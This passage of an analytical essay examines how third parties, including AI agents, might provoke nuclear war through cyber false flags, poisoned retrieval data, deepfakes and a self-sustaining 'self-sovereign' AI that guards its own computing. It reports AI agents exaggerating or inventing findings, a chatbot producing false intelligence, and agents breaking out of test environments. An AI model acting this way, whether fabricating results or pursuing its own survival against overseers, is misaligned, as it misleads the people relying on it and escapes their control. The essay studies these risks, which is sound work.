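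Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. That is half the rate Payne found. The rules, the deadlines, the choice of models and the presence of an opponent probably account for much of the rest.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each model the same question five times. All five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent the model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased nuclear choices by at most 8 percentage points. The identity of the state mattered more. Models advising North Korea chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per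 cent of the time, against 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

The standard answers did not include asking for more information, which is what A most needs to do if C has framed B. The study also has no human answers for comparison, though Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China crisis game, with no nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

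The language of a question can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which a model advises the only nuclear power in a dispute on whether to launch after nine scripted rounds of escalation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The enemy in this test has no nuclear weapons to strike first or retaliate with, so the fear of a nuclear first strike that worried Schelling cannot explain a recommendation to launch.

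These experiments are better evidence about AI advisers than about leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of his or her life to a machine, or blindly follow its advice. But an AI adviser can still influence the decision. If an analyst's software presents a nuclear threat as a reasonable option in one answer out of five, a president may hear that option sooner than otherwise.

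### Why it has not happened

Sceptics can point out that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred, despite decades of crises, false alarms and terrorist attacks. Their strongest argument is that these episodes tested whether blame would lead to force, even when nobody had planned a provocation. Leaders who had a reason to doubt the bad news looked into it. The American commander in 1961 suspected a signal failure, Pakistan's government checked a threatening phone call, and NATO waited for the radar data.

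The record is weaker evidence about what would happen if a capable third party tried hard, because few serious attempts are known. If there had been three and all had failed, the success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ten failures would lower that limit to 26 per cent, and a hundred to 3 per cent. The world has had rival nuclear powers since 1949, and by the same calculation, 77 years without a catalytic nuclear war rule out only an annual chance above about 4 per cent.

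The apparent lack of attempts suggests that the states and groups able to provoke such a war do not want to. If attempts really were few, the risk has probably been low. But some attempts may have gone unreported, because a third party whose forgery fails has good reason to keep quiet about it, and a government that was nearly deceived may do the same.

The crises available for study are also a biased sample. Payne suggests that the norm against using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is, because every recorded crisis between great powers ended without their use.

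## AI agents as tools of provocation

An AI agent can search a network for weaknesses, break in and copy data while its owner checks on it only now and then. Such agents could help C in four ways.

| Effect | Premise it touches | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | C wants the conflict enough to act | A plot with a small chance of success may become worth trying |
| Less skill needed | C wants the conflict enough to act | Groups that had the wish but not the hackers can now try |
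| More attempts at once | C acts, and A blames B | C gets more chances and can attack both rivals together |
| Fewer human traces | A blames B | Investigators find less evidence to set against their suspicion of B, and C has less reason to fear punishment |

None of the four directly changes whether A's leaders decide to use force against whoever they blame. Cheaper tools also don't give anyone a new reason to want a war. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

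Making many attempts is of limited help to C, because each one also risks exposing it. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a war and a 5 per cent chance of exposing C. In a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one starts a war is about 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one exposes C is over 99 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, because once A had caught C, A would doubt later evidence against B. Making many attempts therefore suits a group that does not fear punishment better than a government that does.

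### Johnson's argument

Agents like these did not exist when Johnson argued in 2021 that C could use digital deception instead of a bomb. In his summary for the Modern War Institute, he suggests C might tamper with early-warning satellites and radars, or with the information leaders see. He concedes that tampering with warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to make it easier.

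He also argues that deception works better than it used to. Leaders receive more data than they can check, false stories spread quickly, and governments are automating more of the systems that warn of attacks and control nuclear weapons. People under such pressure make quick, intuitive judgments, and operators may trust their software too much. If he is right, the AI in A's and B's own systems does affect whether blame leads to force, regardless of which tools C uses.

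Johnson's false-flag scenario is the double-sided attack described earlier: a hidden group deceives A and B during a crisis, each blames the other, A strikes first and B fights back. The opening operation is plausible, since small groups now break into company and government networks with AI's help, and B's response to a strike needs little explanation. Mutual blame is harder to support. Past cyber false flags misled investigators for days or months, but Johnson's summary gives no example of two governments deceived about each other at once. To explain why A would strike, he argues from psychology that leaders in a crisis assume the worst and check less carefully. However, governments did check the hoax call to Pakistan in 2008 and the missile in Poland in 2022, which is evidence against him, although neither case involved a very skilled provocateur.

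In the other cyber scenario, C floods social media and crowdsourced intelligence sites during a period of tension with false satellite images, 3D models and location data that seem to show B's mobile missile launchers on the move. A cannot tell whether the reports are true, its military commanders press for a response, and A launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

Anyone can post on such sites, so C could easily start the rumour. But a nuclear-armed state would usually have other sources to check, and the news is ambiguous, because a government may move its launchers either to prepare an attack or to protect them from a first strike. If A thinks the launchers have already scattered, it has less hope of destroying them and so less reason to strike. The scenario is most worrying if A has poor reconnaissance and believes it has caught the launchers just before they disperse. Johnson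 acknowledges that AI detection tools might expose the forgery, or that B might reassure A privately.

Johnson presents both scenarios as fiction. A year later, in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), he judged that AI in isolation was "unlikely to be a strategic game changer". He added that better surveillance might give commanders more time to decide.

### What agents have done in real operations

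In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, sometimes at several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

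Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors would be a particular problem for C, because one invented detail could expose an attempt to frame B.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted this way of working within a year. One criminal operation collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations, several of them government agencies. A political activist ran a month-long campaign using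 stolen access to AI models. Anthropic found no use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the hacking cases. The company chose the most notable cases to publish, so they show what attackers can do but not how common such attacks are.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. This supports the idea that C needs less technical skill than before, but C would still have to plan and manage the operation.

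*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, finds that AI agents are starting to carry out several stages of a cyberattack with minimal human input. In one example from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The victims had weak passwords and no second login check, so the case provides little evidence of how such an attack would fare against well-defended targets.

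Martin (2026) reported on 24 November, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability. A week later, it warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. The two statements are probably compatible, since most attackers do not yet use the best models. The agency also expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

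Agents have therefore made hacking cheaper and made it possible for less skilled people. None of these cases was an attempt to provoke a war, so they are evidence about the tools available to C, but not about whether C's plan would work.

### Can an agent pass for a state's hackers?

In a false flag, C has to break in and also look like B. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested in *Synthetic APTs* whether AI agents could do both. They told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known state groups: three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. The agents attacked two simulated networks across 20 runs while AI defenders tried to stop them.

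| | Company network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 | 10 |
| Result | Attackers won all 10 | Attackers won none |
| Computers compromised per run | 2 to 12 | None in nine runs, 2 in the other |
| Resemblance to the imitated group | 55 to 80% of observed techniques appear in its public profile | Attackers showed only about 4 to 8% of the profile |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that AI makes false flags "trivially accessible" to anyone who can use a model, but their results support a weaker claim. In the early stages, the agents behaved alike whichever group they were imitating. They did not produce custom malware or erase their tracks, although some of the real groups do both. The match of 55 to 80 per cent is hard to interpret because state groups share many techniques, and an agent imitating North Koreans might match a Russian profile nearly as well. The researchers did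 not ask human investigators to name the culprit, which would have been the most direct test. They used only one attacking model, and most of them work for Alias Robotics, a company that develops such agents.

The experiment may be more relevant to anonymous attacks. If everyone's agents behave alike, investigators cannot use the agents' behaviour to choose between suspects. A's leaders then rely on their earlier suspicions, and in a severe crisis they already suspect B.

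### The traces that remain

Investigators have often identified human hackers by habits such as their working hours, language, nicknames and reused code. AI agents can work around the clock, in many languages, and write new code for each job. In one Russian espionage operation that Anthropic describes, agents rewrote the group's malware whenever security software began to recognise it. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that authorship becomes much harder to trace when machines act at scale for a few people. An AI attacker might therefore reveal very little about who built or directed it.

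Generous and colleagues discuss this danger under the heading "Confident attribution becomes impossible". They suggest that AI could produce weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or slow-acting biological weapons, or could spread disinformation that hides the attacker. They cite no real case of either.

AI has also made sophistication a less reliable sign of state involvement in an attack. Investigators relied on this sign for decades, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. This could help B as well as C. If many groups can now mount a skilful attack, skill is weaker evidence against B's government, and A should consider suspects that it would once have dismissed as incapable. Leaders who still assume that a sophisticated attack came from a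 state will blame states too often.

So far, the people who direct the agents have left traces. Anthropic traced the undergraduates' group to the Chinese city of Changsha and knew that one of the two was interviewing for a job at a security company. A French-speaking criminal exposed the address of his own server. Agents can remove hackers' personal habits from an attack, but somebody still has to choose the targets, pay for the computing and collect the results.

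A company that hosts a model can also see what its customers do with it. In 2025, Anthropic mapped the Chinese campaign within about ten days of starting its investigation, banning accounts and warning victims along the way. Most known cyber false flags took longer to uncover, but A's leaders might have only hours.

C can avoid the provider's logs by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Generous and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that such models were not far behind the industry's best. Martin reports that the NCSC attributes attackers' falling costs largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Stolen access also misleads investigators, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. Hosted models therefore provide good evidence against careless attackers,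 but not against a C that has planned how to avoid blame.

AI helps investigators too. *AURA* (2025) tested whether language models could identify attackers from evidence about their operations. The best model picked the right group from more than 150 on its first guess 63 per cent of the time. The model that did best at identifying countries named the right one 83 per cent of the time, and its top two guesses always included it. The tests used older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may well do better.

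However, *AURA* attributes the country result partly to geopolitical patterns in the data. A model that has learned which countries usually attack each other will often be right, but it may be wrong in just the cases where C has framed the victim's usual attacker. Naming the most likely attacker is a different skill from noticing a forgery, and *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) treats them as separate tasks, including one that tests whether a model can tell if a clue is deliberately misleading.

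Speed may be the more important benefit. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the enormous amount of data from the 2025 campaign. If AI shortens an investigation from weeks to days, A's leaders are more likely to learn of a mistake before they punish B. AI would have to shorten it to minutes to help leaders who think missiles are on the way.

### From a break-in to a war scare

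Even a perfect disguise would only persuade A that B had hacked its computers, which rivals do to each other all the time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a review of arguments about how AI will affect hacking, includes the proposition that cyber conflict has escalated within cyberspace but not yet beyond it. To imitate the start of a military attack, C would probably have to interfere with A's early-warning or nuclear command systems.

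Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* notes that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate nuclear command systems, but that the difficulty of gaining remote access and secret control "cannot be overstated". The military network in Balassone and colleagues' experiment was a much easier target than a real nuclear command system, and the agents still failed there, mainly because its designers had divided the network into separate parts. Stronger models might do better.

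C might be able to provoke A without having control. If C let A discover an intruder in A's early-warning systems, it could deliberately cause the kind of alarm that Acton fears spies might cause by mistake. C would still have to get into a very well-protected system, and each intrusion becomes weaker evidence that B is preparing for war as AI-assisted intrusions become more common.

### Who gains most

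Small groups gain the most new hacking ability from AI. Lohn notes that terrorists have historically had little technical skill, while states already have large teams and networks that let them deny involvement. Kempkey and colleagues also expect AI to help small groups, but they assume in their estimates that capable models reach those groups, and they do not predict when that will happen.

The risk of discovery usually deters states more than cost or lack of skill does. In the earlier numerical example, a government with much to lose would not attempt even a free provocation until the chance of discovery fell below 2 per cent. The cases from 2025 and 2026 do not suggest that agents have made hacking nearly that safe, though they exclude attackers who went undetected. States remain the more active attackers in at least one important area. RUSI reports that the head of the NCSC attributes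 75 per cent of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states.

A small group that wants to provoke a war also lacks knowledge that an agent cannot easily supply. To frame B convincingly, the group has to know what B's operations look like to A, including details that A has never published, and what A's leaders would take as a sign of war. Intelligence services spend years collecting such knowledge. Agents might therefore be most useful to a medium-sized state that watches both rivals closely but has few skilled hackers. The agents could do the hacking, and the state's spies could tell them what to imitate.

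## Synthetic media as false evidence

Synthetic media are AI-generated images, audio, video or text that can pass for genuine records. Almost anyone can now produce them, so a third party can forge evidence without hackers or spies. Even if millions of people believe a forgery, it may not influence anyone who commands troops, so C needs a way for it to affect their decisions. It could deceive a leader directly, mislead analysts who study public information, anger voters until their leaders feel they have to act, or make a true denial look false.

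### Deceiving a leader directly

To deceive a leader, C has to reach the leader or a close adviser with a message that seems to call for force. The deception works only if the leader then acts before checking with the government that supposedly sent the message. The hoax call to President Zardari in 2008 led to an air force alert, but the deception failed once Rice called the minister whom the caller had impersonated.

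In 2016, a false web article that needed no AI drew a nuclear warning from Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif. The article named Moshe Ya'alon as Israel's defence minister, although he had left the post seven months earlier. Asif evidently missed the error, but he responded only with words, and neither country is known to have moved any forces. To provoke a conflict, a third party would have needed him to persuade colleagues and generals, who might have checked the name.

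AI makes it easier to impersonate officials. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found the questions out of character and ended the call. The likeness got the impostor a conversation with Cardin, but keeping up the deception also required knowing what Kuleba would say. In the summer of 2025 an impostor used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempts failed.

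### Misleading analysts who use public information

Open-source intelligence is the study of material that anyone can obtain, such as news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. To use this route, C must get a forgery in front of A's analysts and make it consistent with their other sources. The analysts must then pass it on without a warning about its origin. A forgery works better if it comes from a source with a good record, such as the invented online analyst that Panda imagines.

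Forgeries are easier to pass off as real during a war because much of what they show may be true. On 23 June 2025, while Israel was bombing Evin prison in Tehran, a network of fake accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance. Several international news organisations shared it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later exposed the network. Journalists who checked whether Israel had attacked the prison would have found that it had. C could exploit this by adding one false detail to a real event, such as the wrong attacker.

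During the 2026 war with Iran, the *Tehran Times* posted a doctored satellite image that seemed to show a destroyed American radar. Other fakes showed the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* in flames. These images could hardly deceive the US government, which knew the condition of its own forces. A forgery about one rival's forces has a better chance of deceiving the other rival's analysts, who can't check with those forces directly.

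Analysts increasingly ask chatbots to search documents for them, and C could plant documents for the chatbots to find. Zou and colleagues tested such an attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They added five malicious texts per target question to a collection of millions, and the system gave their chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. They knew the questions in advance, which C usually would not. But C might guess some of them in a crisis, when many analysts will ask where B's missile launchers are.

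### Angering the public

If C can deceive voters, it may not need to deceive their leaders. For this to work, the forgery must spread widely and make voters angry at B specifically, the anger must last until the government decides how to respond, and the leader must fear the voters more than a war. In the blame game described earlier, such anger led a government to accuse its suspect on weaker grounds.

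Many fakes circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. In one video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat found that someone had altered footage of a 2024 press conference. The video had almost 700,000 views on X before users attached a correction, and several Indian news outlets reported it as true. Other false reports required no AI, such as Indian television channels' announcement of an Indian naval attack on Karachi that never took place.

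No public account of the fighting traces a strike by either side to one of these fakes. India had already begun its strikes when the altered press conference appeared, and Indians who believed the video would have thought they were winning, which was unlikely to make them demand more force. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his air force in the Senate by citing a front page of Britain's *Daily Telegraph*. The newspaper *Dawn* showed that the page was fabricated. Dar's mistake led only to an embarrassing speech, but it shows that fakes aimed at the public also reach ministers.

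A correction that arrives in time may still leave some of the anger. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some viewers read and believed a warning that the video was fake, but still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt. Johnson adds, in a summary for the Modern War Institute, that people accept or reject a fake mainly according to what they already believe. That would help C if the rivals are old enemies, because voters would already think the worst of B. A leader who knows the truth can still explain it to them, but C gains if the leader stays silent to avoid looking weak.

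### Making a true denial look false

Suppose A accuses B of an attack that C carried out, and B's president denies it on television. If A's leaders think the broadcast might be synthetic, or that B would fake evidence to support it, the denial does little good. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit that liars get from such doubts the "liar's dividend", but here the doubts hurt an honest government. C does not need a good forgery to create them, because a few exposed fakes may be enough to make people suspicious of everything.

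Doubts about whether a video was real have already played a part in an attempted coup. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and then disappeared from public view. The government later released a New Year video in which he looked stiff, and some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers tried to seize power, citing the video as evidence that he was unfit to rule. The coup failed within hours, and forensic analysts found no sign that the video was forged. The soldiers had other grievances, so it is unclear whether they would have acted without the video.

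In March 2026, social media users claimed that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in the war, and that a genuine video of him was AI-made because he seemed to have six fingers on one hand. He then posted a video from a café in which he held up his hands, but some people called that fake too. The claims spread very widely but had no obvious effect on the war.

The route works between governments only if A has no better way to hear from B than television. Rivals usually have embassies, hotlines or an intermediary. The route is more likely to work when a crisis has cut these links, or when A believes that B's message is authentic but that B is lying, because proof of who sent it would not help.

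### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report reached US commanders from inside their own intelligence system. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September, relying on four people familiar with it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out most of the sequence:

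1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other signals. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated in the military.
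4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called the boarding off.

The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. An unnamed source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The second remark is the source's opinion. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but a war would have required several further steps of escalation.

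The chatbot made the first mistake, and the analyst failed to notice it. The second use of AI then made the answer look like the ordinary reports that commanders are used to trusting. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who led the wargame study of hacking and nuclear weapons, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always neglected to ask where their data came from. She says AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while they see less of the sources. According to Defense One (2026), January 2026 research at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models check the results less and less, and sometimes follow an answer they know is wrong.

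CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) says it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating points out that nobody has explained how the officials discovered the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN credits officials who looked into the analyst's report. Ynet says the intelligence on the manifest originated at Special Operations Command Pacific. Neither the command nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's questions.

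Nobody is known to have planted false information, so the episode shows only that a false claim, once in a standard report, can put aircraft in the air against a nuclear power's ship. It doesn't show that an outsider could get the claim into such a report. C would have to plant a document or signal that the chatbot would find, the chatbot would have to draw the conclusion C wanted, and an analyst would have to accept it. The plan would still fail if someone looked closely before the operation began, as someone did in the real case.

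C's task might be easier in one respect, because a planted document would still be there when officials checked the sources, and they would have to recognise it as a forgery. The chatbot's invention had no support outside the report, so a close look at the sources would expose it. How often officials make such checks is uncertain. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors, and that the US military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets.

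Bad data had far worse results on the first day of the same war, when an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated information in the military's targeting software. Again, nobody planted the information, but US forces struck 1,000 targets that day, and the software's users had no time to examine each item closely.

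### How well people and software detect forgeries

Most people are poor at recognising synthetic media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke et al., 2024) tested 1,276 people on a mixture of real and synthetic images, audio and video of the kind they might come across online, and found that they were right 51 per cent of the time.

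Cloned voices are a particular problem for leaders who take telephone calls. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners pairs of recordings. When one was a real voice and the other its AI clone, listeners thought they were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time.

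Software does better, but its results depend heavily on the test. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Chandra and colleagues, collected fakes circulating on social media in 2024, in 52 languages. Freely available detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on these than on older laboratory collections. The best commercial detectors were right about 78 per cent of the time for video, 82 per cent for images and 89 per cent for audio. They were less accurate than human forensic analysts.

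An analyst who uses a detector can also repeat its mistakes. In experiments with about 15,000 people, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh et al., 2022) let viewers change their answers after seeing the software's answer. This helped on average, but when the software was wrong, viewers often gave up a correct answer. Most participants in all these experiments were not intelligence analysts, who would have more time, training and other sources, but the fakes were also older and cruder than those of 2026.

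A detector's value also depends on whether C has access to it. Suppose a clip appears to show B's generals ordering an attack, and A's analysts at first think it is ten times as likely to be forged as genuine. Their detector passes 95 per cent of genuine clips and 10 per cent of forgeries. The figures are illustrative, and each row applies one check to the same starting odds.

| Result of the check | Odds that the clip is forged | Probability |
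|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| A viewer who is right 55% of the time thinks it is real | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| The detector passes it | about 1 to 1 | 51% |
| The detector passes it, but C had made sure it would | 10.5 to 1 | 91% |
| A's satellites see B's forces preparing | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The last row assumes that satellites would detect preparations 80 per cent of the time if the clip were genuine and 1 per cent of the time if it were forged. C can make new versions of a clip until one passes a commercial detector, in which case passing is no evidence that the clip is genuine. C can't keep trying in the same way until A's satellite images support the clip.

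### Secret sources and short deadlines

The main objection to all four routes is that governments have satellites, intercepts and informants, and rarely use force because of a single video. The cases so far mostly support this objection.

| Falsehood | Whom it reached | Known effect on officials |
|---|---|---|
| Hoax call, 2008 | Pakistan's president | Air force alert for about a day |
| Israeli nuclear threat, 2016 | Pakistan's defence minister | Public warning |
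| Altered press conference, May 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of viewers, Indian media | None |
| *Daily Telegraph* page, May 2025 | Pakistan's deputy prime minister | False claim in the Senate |
| Burning aircraft carrier, 2026 | Social media users | Denial |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | US commanders | Aircraft in the air, boarding cancelled |

A falsehood's effect had little to do with how widely it spread. The two that led to military movements reached officials through channels they normally trust, a minister's telephone call and an intelligence report. Neither was a video, and hardly anyone outside government knew of them at the time. C would therefore probably do better to forge a document for one analyst than a video for ten million viewers, though forging the document requires more knowledge of how A's government works.

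The case of the ship also weakens the objection, because the chatbot had classified intercepts as well as public information and still got the answer wrong. Secret sources protect a government only if someone checks the claim against them, which the American officials did at the last moment. Governments with few such sources would also depend more on public information.

Even a forgery that would not convince A's leaders by itself can lead them to strike if other evidence has nearly convinced them that B is about to attack. Suppose they are 75 per cent sure, which is odds of 3 to 1. A forged clip that they judge twice as likely to appear if B is about to attack as if it is not raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. In the earlier example, the state with exposed forces would strike at that probability, but the one with survivable forces would not. The same clip would raise an initial estimate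 of 10 per cent only to 18 per cent.

Fact-checkers often need hours to expose a fake, but leaders who think missiles are coming have only minutes. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis even if nobody means any harm. C could deliberately add to that overload with many mediocre forgeries that each take an analyst a few minutes to dismiss. Leaders with so little time would probably give more weight to radars and satellites than to anything online, so a forgery is more likely to influence them over the preceding days than to trigger a launch in the final minutes.

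## AI systems acting as the third party

People were in charge of all the plots described so far, even if AI agents did the hacking or made the forgeries. In September 2026, Panda proposed that the third party could be an AI agent acting for its own ends. He calls this self-sovereign AI, meaning an agent or group of agents that earns the money for its own computing and runs without human involvement.

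Such an agent might never interact with a nuclear weapons system, so Panda separates this danger from the older fear that AI inside a nuclear command network could start a war. The agent could pay criminals or a militia to start violence along a disputed border between two nuclear-armed neighbours. It could also pose as a human analyst of B's missiles and build a good enough record that A's intelligence services follow the account. During a crisis, it could then publish false evidence that B has moved warheads forward. Panda concedes that A might use its own capable AI agents to detect the forgery.

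In another of his examples, A and B are competing to regulate advanced AI and the computers it runs on, and their rules begin to threaten the machines the agent depends on. The agent might then gain from a crisis between A and B, which it could provoke with a false-flag cyberattack.

Panda's argument has four premises about the agent:

1. It can keep itself running without an owner who could switch it off.
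2. It pursues a goal that a crisis between A and B would serve.
3. It has the means to provoke a crisis.
4. Nobody detects it in time.

As with a human provocateur, A must also blame B and respond with force.

### How close self-sustaining agents are

Panda takes the idea of self-sovereign AI from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, who describe four levels of independence.

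| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks on an account that a person pays for | Closing the account |
| 2 | Earn at least as much as it spends | Shutting down the computer it runs on |
| 3 | Rent new servers and copy itself on to them | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Also change its own methods and code as conditions change | Probably no single company or government acting alone |

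An agent reaches the second level only if its expected income covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and cost would barely break even, but the figures come from different systems, and one week's income doesn't reliably predict the next week's.

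At the third level, what matters is whether the agent can copy itself faster than others can remove the copies. If each copy starts an average of 0.3 new copies a day and hosting companies remove 0.2, the population grows by about 10 per cent a day and doubles in about a week. If the companies remove 0.4, it dies out. (These rates are illustrative.)

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sustaining agent existed yet. Partial examples included Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Most such agents depended on a single source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a platform could ruin them by changing its rules. Qu and colleagues thought the main technical obstacle was that agents made too many mistakes over long tasks, citing a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only about 2.5 per cent of freelance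 projects. That figure is now out of date, and some criminals' agents have since worked for more than a day with little help. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into outside systems and out of their test environments, but that full escape remained hypothetical, though perhaps close.

Hosting companies and governments could make it hard for a self-sustaining agent to keep running. Qu and colleagues reply that this would make such agents rarer but not impossible. Their rarity would not defeat Panda's argument, because he thinks even one would create a new path to catalytic war. But an agent that has to hide from the big providers would probably have to use weaker models and cheaper servers, which would make it less capable.

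An agent could also provoke a crisis without being able to support itself, because running for a few days on someone else's account might be enough. Self-support matters to Panda's argument mainly because a self-supporting agent has computers to protect from regulators and no owner who can switch it off.

### Whether a crisis would serve its goal

Panda worries that an AI agent, even one that isn't hostile to people, might provoke a crisis as a means to an ordinary goal, such as getting more computing power or beating a rival agent. He expects that reasonably well-aligned agents, meaning ones that act as people intend, would not have nuclear war as a goal. Qu and colleagues likewise consider agents that keep the goals their developers gave them, such as surviving or earning a steady income.

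In the computing example, a crisis could easily wreck talks on a joint agreement to restrict AI, but Panda's two states are competing to regulate, and each could carry on alone. During a crisis, they would probably take more control of data centres and search their networks more thoroughly. The agent might do better to move its copies to a third country. If A and B discovered that an AI system had tried to set them against each other, they would have a stronger reason to restrict computing.

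An actual war would threaten an AI agent's survival. The agent needs electricity, working data centres, replacement chips and customers, and a large nuclear war could destroy all of them. An agent that plans for the long term therefore has a strong reason to keep the peace, as most governments do.

As with human provocateurs, this objection is weaker if the agent wants only a crisis or a distant war. It also assumes that the agent plans far ahead. An agent whose only task is to make money on this week's oil price could profit from a war scare without needing its servers to survive the year. An agent might also misjudge the danger, as governments sometimes do. The motive in Panda's computing example is therefore possible but not very convincing, and a narrow, short-term goal may be more dangerous than a desire to survive.

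### What it means for an agent to want a war

Catalytic war requires a third party that acts deliberately. Here, an agent wants a conflict if it chooses its actions because it expects them to cause one, and would try another way if they failed. It does not have to be conscious or enjoy the result. With this test, readers can set aside the dispute over whether AI systems really reason, as Panda asks them to.

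| Case | Who is trying to cause the conflict | Catalytic? |
|---|---|---|
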